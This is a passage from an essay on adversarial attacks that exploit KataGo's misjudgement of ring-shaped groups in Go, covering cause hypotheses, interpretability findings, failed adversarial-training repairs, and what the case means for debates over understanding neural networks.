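KataGo's filters combine each point with its neighbours, so information about a liberty at one end of a group reaches the other end layer by layer. In a ring, that information can return to where it started. Wu's hypothesis is that the network can't detect this repetition, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the ring as very safe.

To simplify greatly, suppose each stone adds its own liberties to a running total and passes the total to the next stone. In a row with two liberties, the total correctly stops at two. In a ring with two liberties, the total is two after one lap, four after two and six after three.

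Wu arrived at this idea mainly by experimenting with positions. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he explains that KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. He edited positions one connection or one liberty at a time and watched how those predictions changed. Large errors appeared only when an edit closed a group into a ring. He had also trained smaller networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board, and in them he could see how far information about a group's safety had spread along it. When RobertJasiek objected that this was guesswork about a black box, Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!"

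KataGo also receives liberty counts in its input, so the hypothesis still has to explain why those counts don't correct the mistake.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on pairs of positions that were almost identical, except that one contained a complete ring and the other a broken one. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. These channels didn't show this difference when the change to the position had nothing to do with a ring. The same channels also changed after Wu trained KataGo on ring positions. But some differences between the old and retrained networks began several layers earlier, so the researchers don't claim that these channels are the source of the problem. They also only measured the activity, whereas Du replaced a channel's numbers in Leela Zero, which gave much stronger evidence of a cause.

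The best account of the failure therefore comes from games and edited positions, and the network's internals give a clue about where to look next.

### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022 Wu began using ring positions he had chosen by hand as the starting points for a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first about 0.08%. By May 2023 this seemed to have worked, since the original opponent won none of 400 games against the new version playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations per move.

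Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. They trained new opponents against each one, because a defence that stops only the attacks it was built for is of little use.

| Version of the program | Opponent's wins at 4,096 simulations | Opponent's wins at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
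| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a different design | not reported | 78% |

The December 2023 version had a second weakness. Another opponent beat it in 91% of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo's play seemed to depend on capturing a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the capture. This attack doesn't involve a ring, and it works less well when KataGo searches further.

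In the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an opponent to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the opponent. With some search, each new KataGo withstood nearly every attack it had met so far. They then trained a new opponent that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing spent on the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations, again with a ring, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo's play, and at equal search the original 2022 version won 66% of its games against the final one.

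The new design tested part of Wu's hypothesis. If the weakness comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer should avoid it, because attention can connect any two points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch, without KataGo's games, and estimated that it reached the level of top professionals. A retrained opponent also beat it with rings. Even the original opponent, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations.

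So filters that look only at neighbours can't be the whole cause, though Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. The remaining cause they suspect is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same tendencies and weaknesses. That fits Wu's point that large rings are too rare in training for a network to gain much by learning to judge them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid handled ring positions better than an ordinary network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

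The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024, and later ones may hold up better. Up to then, Wu and the researchers could stop any particular opponent with little effort, but somebody could then train another. To a human player, the new rings were hardly different from the old ones.

### Two readings of the defeats

People who want networks explained can point out that KataGo did not learn from tens of millions of games what a beginner learns from one rule, that a ring with two liberties is in as much danger as any other group with two liberties. If KataGo had learned that rule, the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it would have made no difference. Instead, each repair worked on the rings used in its training and failed on slightly different ones. The games also didn't show where the rule was missing. Someone who had met Filan's challenge, to know everything that the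 best Go program knows, would have known where it was missing.

The attack shows how useful a short explanation can be. Wang and colleagues' opponent, trained to beat KataGo, won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People who understood the idea behind the attack have since beaten both of those programs, and several others, by hand.

Those who accept opacity can reply that a network with meaningless-looking weights found the attack by playing a great many games, not by explaining anything. The explanations came afterwards, and the most natural one, that the design of KataGo's network was to blame, failed when researchers tested it. On this reading, KataGo's record was never as good as it looked, because its opponents weren't hunting for its mistakes. Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the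 worst cases". In medicine, a tool was acceptable only if it was used on the kind of case on which researchers had tested it, and an opponent trained to find a program's errors is a very different case.

The first reading fits poorly with the history of the discovery. The Financial Times called the flaw previously unknown, but Wu says that it first came to light in 2020 or 2021, and that he tested other programs at the time and found the same misjudgement. So at least one person knew that these programs misjudged rings, and had a fair idea why, well before the attack. Wang and colleagues had not heard of the flaw, and they say that nobody knew an opponent could bring such positions about reliably. Only a trained opponent showed that the flaw could be used to win nearly every game.

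The repairs are just as awkward for the second. In May 2023 KataGo, using search, won every game against the opponent that had exposed its weakness, and a hospital or a bank might well have declared the problem solved. Testing can show that a weakness exists, but a run of good results doesn't show that none is left. After nine rounds of testing and repair, new opponents could still beat the program.

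Researchers could support the first reading by predicting a weakness from a program's internals before any opponent had found it, and then confirming it in play. OpenAI's researchers did this on a tiny scale when a circuit for counting brackets led them to expect errors on long lists. A repair would be stronger evidence. If someone changed the parts of KataGo that misjudge rings, and freshly trained opponents then failed to win with rings of any shape, knowing the cause would have helped fix a weakness that thousands of examples had not.

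The second reading would be stronger if a program trained against a wide enough range of attacks withstood new opponents, even ones that used as much computing as it did, and nobody could say what had changed inside it. Tseng and colleagues think such training may work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so they would first need a way to find attacks with less computing.

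Researchers could also compare the approaches directly by giving two teams the same new Go program, the same computing budget and a few months. One team could examine the weights, and the other could only play against the program. Each would list the weaknesses it found and repair what it could. A third team would then train new opponents against both repaired versions.
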